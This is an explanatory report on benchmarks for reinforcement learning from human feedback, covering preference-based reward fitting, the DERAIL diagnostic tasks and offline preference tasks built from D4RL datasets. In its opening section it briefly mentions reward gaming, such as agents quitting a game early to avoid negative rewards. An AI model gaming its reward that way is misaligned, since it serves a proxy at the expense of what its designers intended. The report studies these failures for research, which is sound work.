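# Benchmarks for reinforcement learning from human feedback: what they test and what they leave out

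## How agents learn from comparisons, and what a benchmark of this needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns its goal from people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of from a numerical reward an engineer has written. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, video games and, most visibly, language models such as ChatGPT. An RLHF benchmark is a common set of tasks and rules for comparing methods. Outside language modelling, the tasks are mostly control problems, such as making a simulated robot walk or steering a car through traffic. These benchmarks are awkward to build because the easiest way by far to score a method is with a programmed reward, which RLHF is designed to do without.

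### Rewards, and why anyone would want to learn them

In reinforcement learning an agent (the program that learns) interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. For a simulated one-legged robot, the state might list the joint angles and speeds, the action might set the force at each joint, and the reward might be the distance covered since the last step. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. The rewards over a whole run add up to the return, in which later rewards usually count for a little less:

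$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training adjusts the policy, now usually a neural network, to maximize the expected return. In principle, the reward is the agent's only source of information about what the task is.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation is risky because the agent will maximise the approximation rather than what its designer intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human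 Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and reward by hand. Methods that learn from human feedback instead collect a small number of human judgements, fit a reward function to them, and use that function to score everything else. In this report, the task reward is the one programmed into an environment, and the learned reward is the one that the method infers from feedback and trains the agent to maximise.

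According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up with deep learning. Their agents learned simulated robotics tasks and Atari video games from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The main benchmarks all build on this procedure.

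### The loop

The agent first runs its current policy in the environment and stores the resulting states and actions. Early on, its behavior is mostly aimless, which gives a judge little basis for choosing between behaviors. PEBBLE, a later method that is now a standard baseline, therefore begins by training the agent to visit as many different states as it can (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *B-Pref*).

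Next the program cuts short stretches, called segments, out of the stored behaviour and picks pairs of them to show to a judge. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds. The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random, but they trained several reward models, each on a different resampling of the labels, and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If a fraction $p$ of the models predicts that the judge will prefer the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when they all agree and largest when they split evenly. In some of their tasks, this rule gave worse results than random picking.

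Each pair is a query, and the judge, or teacher, answers it with a preference label: first better, second better, or equal. If the teacher cannot compare the two, the program drops the pair. The teachers in 2017 were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds to answer an average query. A teacher can also be a program. A scripted teacher computes each segment's task reward and bases its answer on it. An oracle teacher is a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with more task reward.

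The method then fits the learned reward to all the labels so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on that reward. New pairs are drawn from the improved policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The learned reward keeps changing while the agent trains on it, so rewards stored with old experience go out of date. PEBBLE therefore recomputes all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

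### From labels to a reward function

A label names a winner and gives no number, so fitting a reward needs some assumption about how numbers turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the learned reward summed over the steps of a segment $\sigma$. The model then gives the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 as

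$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

If the current learned reward gives the two segments totals of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To measure how badly the predictions fit the labels, the method uses the cross-entropy loss,

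$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[y \log q + (1-y) \log (1-q)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, $q$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, and $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose the first segment, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a label that agrees with the prediction costs $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$, and one that contradicts it costs 1.31. A tie costs 0.81, and the fit can lower that only by moving the two totals closer together. Training changes the reward network so as to shrink the sum.

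The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73. The learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on it. For the same reason, nobody can check a learned reward just by subtracting the task reward from it.

The formula allows too little for human error. When two totals are ten points apart, it gives the higher one a probability above 0.9999 of winning, but a tired contractor can press the wrong key on an easy pair as well as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random, which caps any prediction at 0.95. The cap reduces the loss from one wrong answer on such a pair from about 10 to about 3. Another limit is harder to fix. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that models of this type force preferences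 into a consistent order, so no reward function can fit a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

With this method, agents trained on 700 human answers per task came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, for which contractors gave 5,500 answers per game. The one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, which had no task reward, from 900 queries answered in under an hour.

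### Online and offline learning

The loop above is online, meaning the agent gathers new behaviour while it learns. In offline learning, as Fu (2020) defines it in *D4RL*, the policy is learned from a static dataset. D4RL is a widely used collection of such datasets. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied this to preferences. Their method draws the queries from recorded behaviour, fits a reward to the answers, and trains a policy on the same recordings without taking any new actions. For a physical robot, this removes the danger of trial and error. The agent can also learn behaviour that no single recording shows. From recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points, their agent learned to circle a maze counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit.

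Offline learning is attractive for a benchmark because people can label a dataset once and everyone can reuse the labels. However, nobody can ask about behaviour the dataset lacks. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected all their queries at the start of training. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue during training. Their result suggests a risk in relying on offline labels, but it doesn't directly test fully offline learning, because the agent could still reach situations that the early queries had missed.

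### Why comparisons

People can also express a judgement by demonstrating the task, and a program can then imitate them or infer a reward from what they did. This requires someone who can do the task, which is a problem when the task is to control a six-legged body. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. People can also rate a single segment, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested the fitting separately, by giving the method the exact task reward of each segment as a score. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in scale, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

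More recent work, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), also supports this. It converted scores that 50 people had given in real time into preferences. When the feedback was good, learning from these preferences beat fitting the scores directly. A version that combined the evaluators by voting did best in every condition.

A comparison conveys little because it identifies the winner without giving the reason. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model can therefore learn to reward a feature that merely happens to accompany the better segments. One remedy is to collect the reason too. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reward models fitted to preferences alone with models fitted to preferences and stated reasons. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built an annotation platform for five kinds of feedback, including ratings, boxes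 drawn around important objects and marks on key moments, but ran their large-scale experiments only on comparisons.

### The four parts of a benchmark

To compare two of these methods fairly, a researcher has to settle the tasks or datasets, the source of the labels, the query budget and the score.

The tasks must not reveal the goal except through feedback. Many environments end a run when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this alone that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings and added a penalty to the task reward instead, so the agent had to learn about falling from the feedback.

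Labels come from people or from a script, and cost strongly favours the script. By the 2017 estimate, 5,000 human labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 of computing for the same training run. That is cheap for one run, but Lee and colleagues repeated each setting ten times, which at that rate would take about 50 hours of labelling for one method on one task with one kind of teacher. Human labels also vary in how independent they are of the task reward. For one experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of animations of a robot arm opening a window, and the interface showed each segment's total reward above it as a "soft reference".

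The query budget is the maximum number of queries a method may make. Without a limit, a method could look better simply by making more. Budgets vary widely. Those five volunteers answered 400 queries, 20 after every 10,000 steps of training, while the small navigation tasks in *PB²* (2025) allow between 4 and 20.

Benchmarks usually score a method by hiding the task reward from the learner, having a scripted teacher use that reward to answer comparisons, and then measuring how much of it the trained agent collects. *PB²* still does this, with a teacher that answers at random when two segments are nearly equal. This approach makes sense if the preferences really do come from a known reward function, because a good method should then end up with a high return on that function. The backflips had no such function, so Christiano and colleagues could only publish videos and let people judge. Lee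 and colleagues say they would rather use real people, but they simulate them because nobody has access to a person's reward function.

The main suites focus on different parts of a benchmark. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the tasks, which are tiny so that each tests a single ability or common flaw. B-Pref (2021) focuses on the source of labels, using scripted teachers that make various human-like errors. The tasks based on D4RL, which began with *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) and which Shin and colleagues extended in 2023, focus on finding datasets where the quality of the learned reward affects the result. Uni-RLHF (2024) also focuses on the source of labels, but uses about 100 paid crowd workers instead of scripted teachers, and their answers cover 30 tasks.

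## Small diagnostic tasks: DERAIL

When a method fails to teach a simulated robot to walk, the low score doesn't show why. The learned reward may fit the labels badly, the agent may never have tried anything like a step, or the code may have a sign error. Freire and colleagues built DERAIL to help researchers tell such causes apart, using a set of diagnostic tasks, the smallest of which has only three states.

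Small diagnostic tasks are modeled on unit tests in software. A unit test checks one piece of a program by itself, such as whether a function sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a customer would. This is more realistic but slow and less reliable, and when the test fails, the programmer still has to find the fault. Narrow tests are especially useful in machine learning because a small coding decision can change the results a great deal, and a program with a bug often still learns something.

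Freire and colleagues designed the tasks by three rules. *Isolation* means that each task tests one thing, either an ability, such as ignoring noise, or the absence of a known flaw. *Parsimony* means keeping tasks as simple as possible, so that many kinds of algorithm can run on them and each run is quick enough to repeat many times. *Coverage* means that the suite as a whole should test a broad range of abilities. The paper makes the strong claim that coverage "gives confidence" that an algorithm which passes every task will do well on general tasks.

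### The methods and the scoring

The suite tests methods that learn from demonstrations and methods that learn from comparisons. Behavioural cloning, the simplest of the demonstration methods, copies the expert's action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is similar, but aims to produce a reusable reward function. Two older methods, maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also infer a reward from demonstrations, but were run only on the tasks with few states. Only the method by Christiano and colleagues, called the preference learner from here on, learned from comparisons. Freire and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement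 learning algorithm on the task reward, to see how well an agent could do when given the goal.

The researchers trained every algorithm for 500,000 steps and repeated each run with 15 random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices). A score of 0 means the agent did as well as one acting at random, and 1 means it matched the expert. They calculated the trained policy's expected return exactly in tasks with a finite number of states, and averaged the return over 1,000 episodes (runs from start to finish) in the others. Measurement error is therefore small, and most of the spread between seeds comes from the training itself.

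DERAIL took the algorithms from public code libraries and left most settings at their defaults, so a low score may reflect a poor default rather than a weakness in the method. It ran three implementations of GAIL and two of AIRL, which allowed a partial check for this problem. It ran only one implementation of the preference learner, with two forms of reward function, so the preference learner's results are the least certain to hold for other implementations.

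### A shortcut with a bad side

RiskyPath has four states. From the start, the agent can walk to the goal through a middle state, which always works. It can also take a shortcut, which leads straight to the goal half the time and into a pit the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the pit -100. The agent can leave neither, and it collects the reward again at every step it spends there. An episode lasts five steps, so the totals are:

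- safe path: one step in the middle state and four at the goal, for a return of 4
- shortcut, lucky: five steps at the goal, for a return of 5
- shortcut, unlucky: five steps in the pit, for a return of -500

On average the shortcut returns (5 - 500)/2 = -247.5, so any sensible agent takes the safe path.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gets this wrong because of how it models the expert. It assumes that an expert produces a whole trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of states and actions in an episode) with probability proportional to the exponential of its return, $p(\tau) \propto \exp R(\tau)$. This is the Bradley-Terry rule extended from two options to all possible trajectories. Under it,

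$$\frac{p(\text{lucky shortcut})}{p(\text{safe path})} = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{4}} \approx 2.7$$

and the unlucky shortcut has a probability of practically zero. In other words, the model treats the lucky shortcut as something the expert could simply choose. Nobody can choose it, because taking the shortcut means accepting the pit half the time. As expected, the method did poorly on this task. Maximum causal entropy, a later version that accounts for chance in the environment, did well. The other methods score individual steps and not whole trajectories, which avoids the problem.

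RiskyPath is easier for a preference learner than it looks. An oracle teacher's answers show that the goal is better than the middle state and that the pit is worse. However, no segment contains both the goal and the pit, so no answer shows how many steps at the goal would make up for one in the pit. The learned reward could therefore put the pit only just below the middle state. With the middle state at 0 and the goal at 1, the shortcut would then have an average learned return of about 2.5 and the safe path 4, so the agent would still take the safe path and pass. If the safe path took four steps to reach the goal, it would return only 2, and the agent would take the shortcut under the same learned reward. The task as it stands can't reveal that a learned reward underestimates a rare disaster, which one would want to know.

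### Episodes that end early

The two EarlyTerm tasks test for a common flaw in the code of imitation methods. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends after ten steps, or it can enter a final state, which ends the episode at once. Every state gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and -1 in EarlyTerm-. The agent should therefore avoid the final state in the first task and enter it as soon as it can in the second, which takes two steps.

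The flaw is giving the final state a value of zero, because a learned reward has no natural zero. If the learned rewards are all about 0.5, the agent earns more by prolonging the episode, and if they are all about -0.5, it earns more by ending it. Its choice to stay or leave therefore depends on an arbitrary implementation detail, regardless of what the expert did.

Two of the three implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm-, while the third did the reverse. On a walking task where episodes end when the robot falls, the first two would have an advantage unrelated to how well they imitate.

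The preference learner had a different problem because it compares segments of equal length. Every state in an EarlyTerm task has the same reward, so every comparison is a tie and the labels contain no information. The agent is left with its randomly initialized reward function, which is sometimes good enough in a problem this small. Some runs scored like an expert and others like a random agent. If the teacher compared whole episodes instead, a single comparison between ten steps and two could show whether the agent should prolong the episode or end it early.

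Ending episodes early can also reveal the goal. The documentation of imitation, a code library of such methods whose developers also maintain the DERAIL tasks, gives two standard examples. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it drives up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. According to the documentation, a method can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. If the reward for each step is positive, the agent prolongs the episode by keeping the pole up. If it is negative, the agent shortens the episode by driving quickly to the top of the hill. The documentation also cites an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations.

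Kostrikov and colleagues published a correction for the bias, but it doesn't stop the leak. According to the documentation, the correction lets all algorithms exploit the endings equally well. The developers recommend fixed-length episodes instead, and by default their library raises an error when someone trains GAIL, AIRL or the preference learner without them. They allow exceptions, such as a robot solving a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over, because staying upright is a small part of that task. Offline datasets can have a related weakness, where even a constant reward is enough for a good score.

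### Ten right choices in a row

Branching tests whether an agent explores enough to find the good options. The agent makes ten choices in a row with two options each. A wrong choice leaves it in a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 point for getting all ten right, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

An oracle teacher can prefer one episode to another only if exactly one of them succeeded. For two random episodes, the chance of this is about 1 in 512, and all other comparisons are ties. With 700 queries, as many as Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, the method would get on average one or two answers that are informative about the goal, and about a quarter of runs would get none.

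An agent that kept choosing at random would still reach the goal about 49 times in 500,000 steps, but the preference learner soon starts to maximise a learned reward that it has fitted almost entirely to ties. According to Freire and colleagues, it also has to find the goal several times before the learned reward changes much. In their tests, it scored lower on Branching than the methods that learn from demonstrations. Those methods don't need to search, since every demonstration shows all ten correct choices.

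InitShift reverses this advantage. The environment is a small tree in which the agent goes left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves, worth 1, -1, -1 and 2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and always goes right twice to collect the 2. The learner starts at the left branch and has to choose between the leaves worth 1 and -1. The expert never visits that branch, so its demonstrations can't help. Some methods did worse than random because they had learned that going right is good, and going right from the left branch leads to the -1. Only the preference learner succeeded. It is trained on comparisons of its own behaviour, and one comparison of the two leaves is enough.

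Branching and InitShift show that demonstrations help most when a good result is hard to find by chance, and that comparisons help most when the agent ends up somewhere the expert never went. This is the most useful result from the two tasks, and averaging their scores would hide it.

### Noise, size and unfamiliar states

The other five tasks resemble ordinary control and classification problems.

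| Task | What the agent has to do | What the task isolates |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | Walk from a corner of a 5-by-5 grid to the centre and stay there, while 20 random numbers accompany its coordinates | Ignoring irrelevant inputs |
| Parabola | Follow a randomly drawn curve for 20 steps by choosing how far to move up or down | Choosing actions on a continuous scale |
| LargestSum | Look at 50 random numbers and say which half has the larger sum | Handling many inputs |
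| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal ten squares away from a random place on a large grid | Coping with situations it has not met in training |
| Sort | Put four random numbers in order by swapping two at a time | Learning a rule that compares inputs with each other |

Implementations of the same algorithm also performed differently on these tasks. One version of GAIL did much worse than the other two on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. On Parabola, one version of AIRL came close to the expert and the other did worse than random. A comparison using one implementation each of GAIL and AIRL could therefore rank either algorithm first, depending on which implementations were chosen.

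Behavioural cloning matched the expert on LargestSum and ProcGoal and nearly did on NoisyObs, but it was close to random on Parabola and earned nothing on Sort. Freire and colleagues suspect that it generalises less well than methods that learn a reward. ProcGoal doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its grid allows about 800,000 combinations of start and goal, and 500,000 training steps are enough for fewer than 17,000 episodes, so the learner starts from at most about 2% of those combinations. The researchers suggest that generalising is easier there because positions and moves are whole numbers. If so, ProcGoal and Sort test different kinds of generalisation.

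The preference learner's results depended on whether its learned reward was based on states alone or on pairs of states and actions. The state-only version did poorly on LargestSum because the state is the same whichever half the agent picks, so its reward couldn't depend on the choice. On Sort, the state-only version scored higher than any other method that had to infer the goal. Even the agent trained directly on the task reward sometimes fell short of the expert on Sort, so a middling score there doesn't mean the learned reward is wrong.

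The strangest result came from NoisyObs, where Freire and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant inputs from 5 to 500, using a slightly larger grid, 24 seeds and 3 million training steps. As expected, the best runs got worse as noise increased. But the runs also became more alike, and the preference learner's average score was higher with 50 irrelevant inputs than with 5, and lower again with 500.

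The researchers conjecture that noise makes the agent's behaviour more varied. With few irrelevant inputs, the agent may settle early on a bad habit, and the teacher then sees little else. With 50, it explores more and shows the teacher a wider range of behaviour, which seems to outweigh the damage the noise does to the reward model. If that is right, NoisyObs breaks the isolation rule for preference learners, because a higher score could mean either that a method ignores noise well or that it explores well.

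### Three repairs

The preference learner's average scores across the suite were reasonable, but some runs matched the expert while others did little better than random. Freire and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the queries, which come from an agent trained to maximise the current learned reward. If the agent reaches an excellent state that no query has covered, the learned reward there is more or less arbitrary, and so probably lower than for a fairly good state the teacher has already approved. Training then steers the agent away from the excellent state, and the teacher never judges it. Choosing pairs by the reward models' disagreement can't help much when the recordings don't include the best behaviour.

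They tried three changes to the code, each meant to keep the queries varied:

- **Slower policy.** They lowered the policy's learning rate, so that its actions stay close to random for longer.
- **Epsilon-greedy sampling.** When the agent generates behaviour for the teacher to compare, it takes a random action 10% of the time.
- **Exploration bonus.** The agent earns extra reward for states and actions that are rare in past queries. To measure rarity, the program trains one network to imitate the output of another, fixed network with random weights. It trains only on behaviour that has gone to the teacher, so the imitation is poor, and the bonus large, wherever the teacher has seen little.

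All three changes raised scores on NoisyObs and Branching, though the slower policy helped only modestly on Branching. Epsilon-greedy sampling and the bonus also helped a lot on LargestSum, probably because they balanced the labels better. The bonus did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal. Both tasks have so many states that the agent can always find new ones, and the researchers think it spent too much time exploring. Epsilon-greedy sampling was the most dependable, scoring about the same as the original or much better on every task.

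Epsilon-greedy sampling with 10% random actions flips each choice in Branching with probability 0.05, because a random action still picks the intended option half the time. If a policy has settled on nine correct choices and one wrong one, it reaches the goal with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^9$, or about 3%, which is 32 times the success rate of a random agent. If it has settled on five wrong choices, it reaches the goal about once in four million episodes, far less often than a random agent. Epsilon-greedy sampling is therefore good at correcting a policy that is nearly right, but it has to be used before the policy settles on many wrong choices. PEBBLE addresses the same problem by exploring before the first query.

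The case study shows the value of small tasks. On a walking robot, the bonus might have slightly raised or lowered the score, with no way to tell that it helped exploration and hurt something else. The evidence for the fixes is weaker, because Freire and colleagues changed only one implementation and tested it only on the suite that had exposed the fault.

### How much a pass is worth

DERAIL makes learning from people look easier than it is, because no people take part. An oracle teacher answers the preference learner's queries, so DERAIL, unlike B-Pref, can't test how a method copes with wrong or inconsistent answers. The demonstrations come from an expert that follows a calculated optimal policy in the small tasks and a hand-written procedure in the rest. Each method received as many demonstration steps as training steps. For Branching, that means 50,000 perfect episodes, while a person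 demonstrating a task to a robot might manage a few dozen.

Nobody watches clips in DERAIL either, and for some tasks a person would probably struggle to judge one. In LargestSum, for example, a person would need a calculator to judge the agent's answer, because the two halves of the list each add up to about 12.5 and usually differ by less than 2.

On Branching, by contrast, a person might be a better teacher than the program. The program scores a tie when one agent goes wrong at the first choice and another at the ninth, but a person who knew the route would probably prefer the second agent for getting further. Two random episodes go wrong at the same point about a third of the time, so the person would give a useful answer to about two queries in three, compared with one in 512 for the program. With credit for partial progress, the whole route doesn't have to be found by luck. The preference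 learner's failure on Branching is therefore partly due to how the benchmark makes its labels. It would also occur in a real project if the person could recognise only complete success.

DERAIL also has gaps in coverage. Freire and colleagues mention robustness to changes in how the environment responds to actions as something a suite might test, but none of their tasks changes this between expert and learner. The nearest task, InitShift, changes only the starting point. The task specifications also set no query budget, so the suite doesn't show which of two methods needs fewer answers, though this is the main practical question when people have to provide the answers.

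Freire and colleagues would accept much of this, since they present the suite as a complement to realistic benchmarks and concede that diagnostic tasks are less realistic than end-to-end tests. That is a fair defence of how they use failures. An implementation of GAIL that does worse than random on EarlyTerm- is biased, and anyone who plans to use it where episodes can end early should fix that bias first. A failure on a three-state problem is also easy to investigate.

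Freire and colleagues' paper doesn't show that an algorithm which passes every DERAIL task will do well on general tasks, because they ran no larger task. To test this, someone could rank a dozen methods on DERAIL and on a set of robotics tasks and see whether the rankings agree, or add epsilon-greedy sampling to the preference learner on Atari and see whether it still helps. There are reasons to expect only loose agreement. Passing Branching at its default length shows that a method can find a reward that turns up once in a thousand random tries. With twenty choices, it would turn up once in a million. Users can raise a task's difficulty this way but can't combine different kinds of difficulty, whereas controlling a walking robot involves continuous actions, many inputs and exploration all at once. DERAIL is best used like a unit test, to catch faults before running larger tests.

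### The code today

The tasks are part of seals, a free code library whose name stands for "Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications". The library also includes what HumanCompatibleAI's *seals User Guide* calls renovated environments, which are standard benchmarks with accidental hints about the reward removed, such as episode endings and scores visible to the agent. Atari games often show the score on the screen, where an agent could learn to read it. Contributors later masked the score in seven games, according to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* page.

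Freire and colleagues expected to extend the set of diagnostic tasks as users responded, but the list in seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* contains only the tasks from the 2020 paper. In August 2023 the developers moved the library to Gymnasium, a widely used standard for connecting agents to environments. The HumanCompatibleAI activity log shows one more change to the main code, a small fix for Python 3.9 in September 2023. A June 2025 copy of the project's record lists no later changes, though HumanCompatibleAI still described seals there as an "early beta" under active development. It had 46 GitHub stars at the time. The companion library of algorithms, HumanCompatibleAI's *Imitation Learning Baseline Implementations*, had 1,443 stars in March 2025, according to its record, and its developers had updated it that January.

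## Preference tasks built from D4RL datasets

The preference tasks built on D4RL are larger than DERAIL's tiny ones, and the agent has to learn them from recordings alone, whereas in DERAIL it can practise while it learns. D4RL was made for ordinary offline learning, so its recordings include the task reward at every step. Shin and colleagues hid those rewards to see whether preferences could replace them. They also tested whether the agent needed an informative reward at all, and on most of the datasets they tried, it hardly needed one.

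### The recordings

A D4RL task consists of a dataset, usually of about a million steps, and a simulator. The agent trains only on the dataset, and the simulator is then used to measure how much task reward the agent collects. Several tasks often share a simulator and differ only in who or what produced the data.

In the Maze2D tasks, the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed goal. A planning program made the recordings by steering the ball from one randomly chosen place to the next, so most of the recorded trips have nothing to do with the goal used for scoring. The agent has to combine parts of different trips, which Fu calls stitching. For example, if one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the agent can learn to go from A to C.

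The simulated walkers include halfcheetah, a flat two-legged robot rewarded for running forward, and hopper, a one-legged robot. Their datasets differ in the skill of the agent that produced them. "Random" recordings come from an untrained agent, "medium" ones from an agent whose training stopped partway, and "expert" ones from a fully trained agent. "Medium-replay" contains everything the medium agent experienced while learning, and "medium-expert" combines medium and expert data in equal parts. Halfcheetah-medium holds 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, according to *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026).

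The kitchen tasks use human demonstrations of a robot arm that opens a microwave, moves a kettle and does similar jobs to put the kitchen in a required arrangement. In kitchen-complete, every demonstration completes all the required jobs in order, but the dataset has only 3,680 steps. The other two kitchen datasets are much larger and include irrelevant jobs. In the traffic tasks, called Flow, a program controls the automated vehicles on a ring road or at a merge to keep all the traffic moving. Some of the traffic recordings come from a standard model of human driving and others from random acceleration.

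Fu puts such different tasks on one scale in the same way as DERAIL, with a random agent at 0 but an expert at 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

For halfcheetah, the expert is an agent trained online, with a return of 12,135.

### Replacing the reward with preferences

In OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning), Shin and colleagues remove the task reward from a D4RL dataset, learn a reward function from comparisons of recorded segments, and use it to assign a reward to every step. Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the dataset.

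On the D4RL tasks, an oracle teacher answers the queries. In the mazes, it uses a task reward that rises smoothly as the ball nears the goal, so it can rank two segments even if the ball doesn't reach the goal in either. The query budgets are small. The program starts with 5 random pairs in the mazes and adds one per round. For halfcheetah, whose state has 17 numbers compared with the maze's 4, it starts with 50 pairs and adds 10 per round.

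The main experiments use advantage-weighted regression (AWR) for the final step. AWR imitates the recorded actions, using the reward only to give more weight to those that led to a better return than usual from the same state.

### The constant-reward test

When an agent trained this way does well, the learned reward may deserve the credit, or the agent may simply have copied good recordings. To find out which datasets can distinguish the two, Shin and colleagues ran AWR on 17 of them with the task reward, then with a reward of zero at every step, and then with the dataset's average reward at every step. They also scored an agent acting at random. From the four scores they calculated

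$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(G - \max(A, Z, U),\ 0)}{G - \min(A, Z, U)} \times 100\%$$

where $G$ is the score with the task reward, $A$ with the average reward, $Z$ with zeros, and $U$ the score of the random agent. At 0%, the task reward was no better than the best of the three uninformative alternatives.

On maze2d-umaze, the smallest maze, AWR scored 104.4 with the task reward, 56.5 with the average reward and 55.0 with zero reward, while the random agent scored 49.5. The degradation is (104.4 - 56.5)/(104.4 - 49.5), which Shin and colleagues give as 87.3%. On halfcheetah-medium, the scores in the same order were 4,096.0, 3,984.4, 3,898.3 and -285.8, so the degradation is 111.6/4,381.8, or 2.5%. An agent that copies the maze recordings wanders between random places, whereas one that copies halfcheetah-medium already runs like a half-trained robot, and AWR learned little from those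 recordings that was better.

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets: maze2d-umaze (87.3%), maze2d-medium (86.3%), flow-merge-random (57.7%), kitchen-complete (25.0%) and halfcheetah-random (20.0%). They concluded that random recordings and recordings made for many different purposes are the most suitable for testing reward learning.

Expert-only datasets are unsuitable because an agent that copies them indiscriminately is still copying an expert, and AWR does this when the reward is zero. The argument is sound, but the AWR scores are poor evidence for it. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR scored 467.8 with the task reward and 511.1 with the average reward, far below the expert reference of 12,135. The degradation is 0% because AWR failed both times. The scores of BEAR, another offline algorithm, are better evidence, at 11,329 with the task reward and 11,269 with the average.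 A low degradation percentage can therefore mean either that the agent didn't need the reward or that it couldn't learn the task even with it.

The formula can also give a high degradation percentage when the scores barely differ. If the task reward scored 101 and all three alternatives scored 100, the degradation would be 100%, because the denominator would shrink along with the gap between the scores. The raw scores are therefore worth reading alongside the percentages.

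### How firm the list of five is

All these scores are averages over three random seeds, and two of the five datasets are borderline. The printed scores for halfcheetah-random give a degradation of 19.98%, while the rule was "over 20%". The 2021 version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, divided the gap by the task-reward score alone. For halfcheetah-random that score was only 11.0, so the same results gave a degradation of 539.1%. The threshold then was 25%, and kitchen-complete's degradation was exactly 25%. With the new formula and the old threshold, halfcheetah-random would have been excluded.

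The kitchen scores are given to only one decimal place, which is too few to calculate degradation accurately. Kitchen-complete scores 0.3 with the task reward and 0.3 with zeros, which would give a degradation of 0%. The published 25% must come from digits lost in rounding. Scores of 1/3 and 1/4, for example, would produce it. For kitchen-mixed, the published degradation is 16.7%, although the average reward scored 0.5 and the task reward 0.3. The formula gives 0% for those scores, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

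Kitchen-complete is also a strange choice for the list, since every demonstration in it completes the task. Fu describes it as easy for imitation learning and reports a raw score of 1.4 for behavioural cloning, on a scale that seems to run to 4. If Shin and colleagues used the same scale, their agent rarely finished any of the four jobs.

They repeated the test with three other offline algorithms, BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but reported those results with the 2021 formula. The percentages below come from applying the 2023 formula to all the scores except those in the kitchen row, which keeps the published figures because of the rounding. The last row is a dataset they did not select.

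| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87% | 81% | 32% | 75% |
| maze2d-medium | 86% | 74% | 0% | 71% |
| flow-merge-random | 58% | 94% | 0% | 37% |
| kitchen-complete | 25% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| halfcheetah-random | 20% | under 1% | under 1% | 96% |
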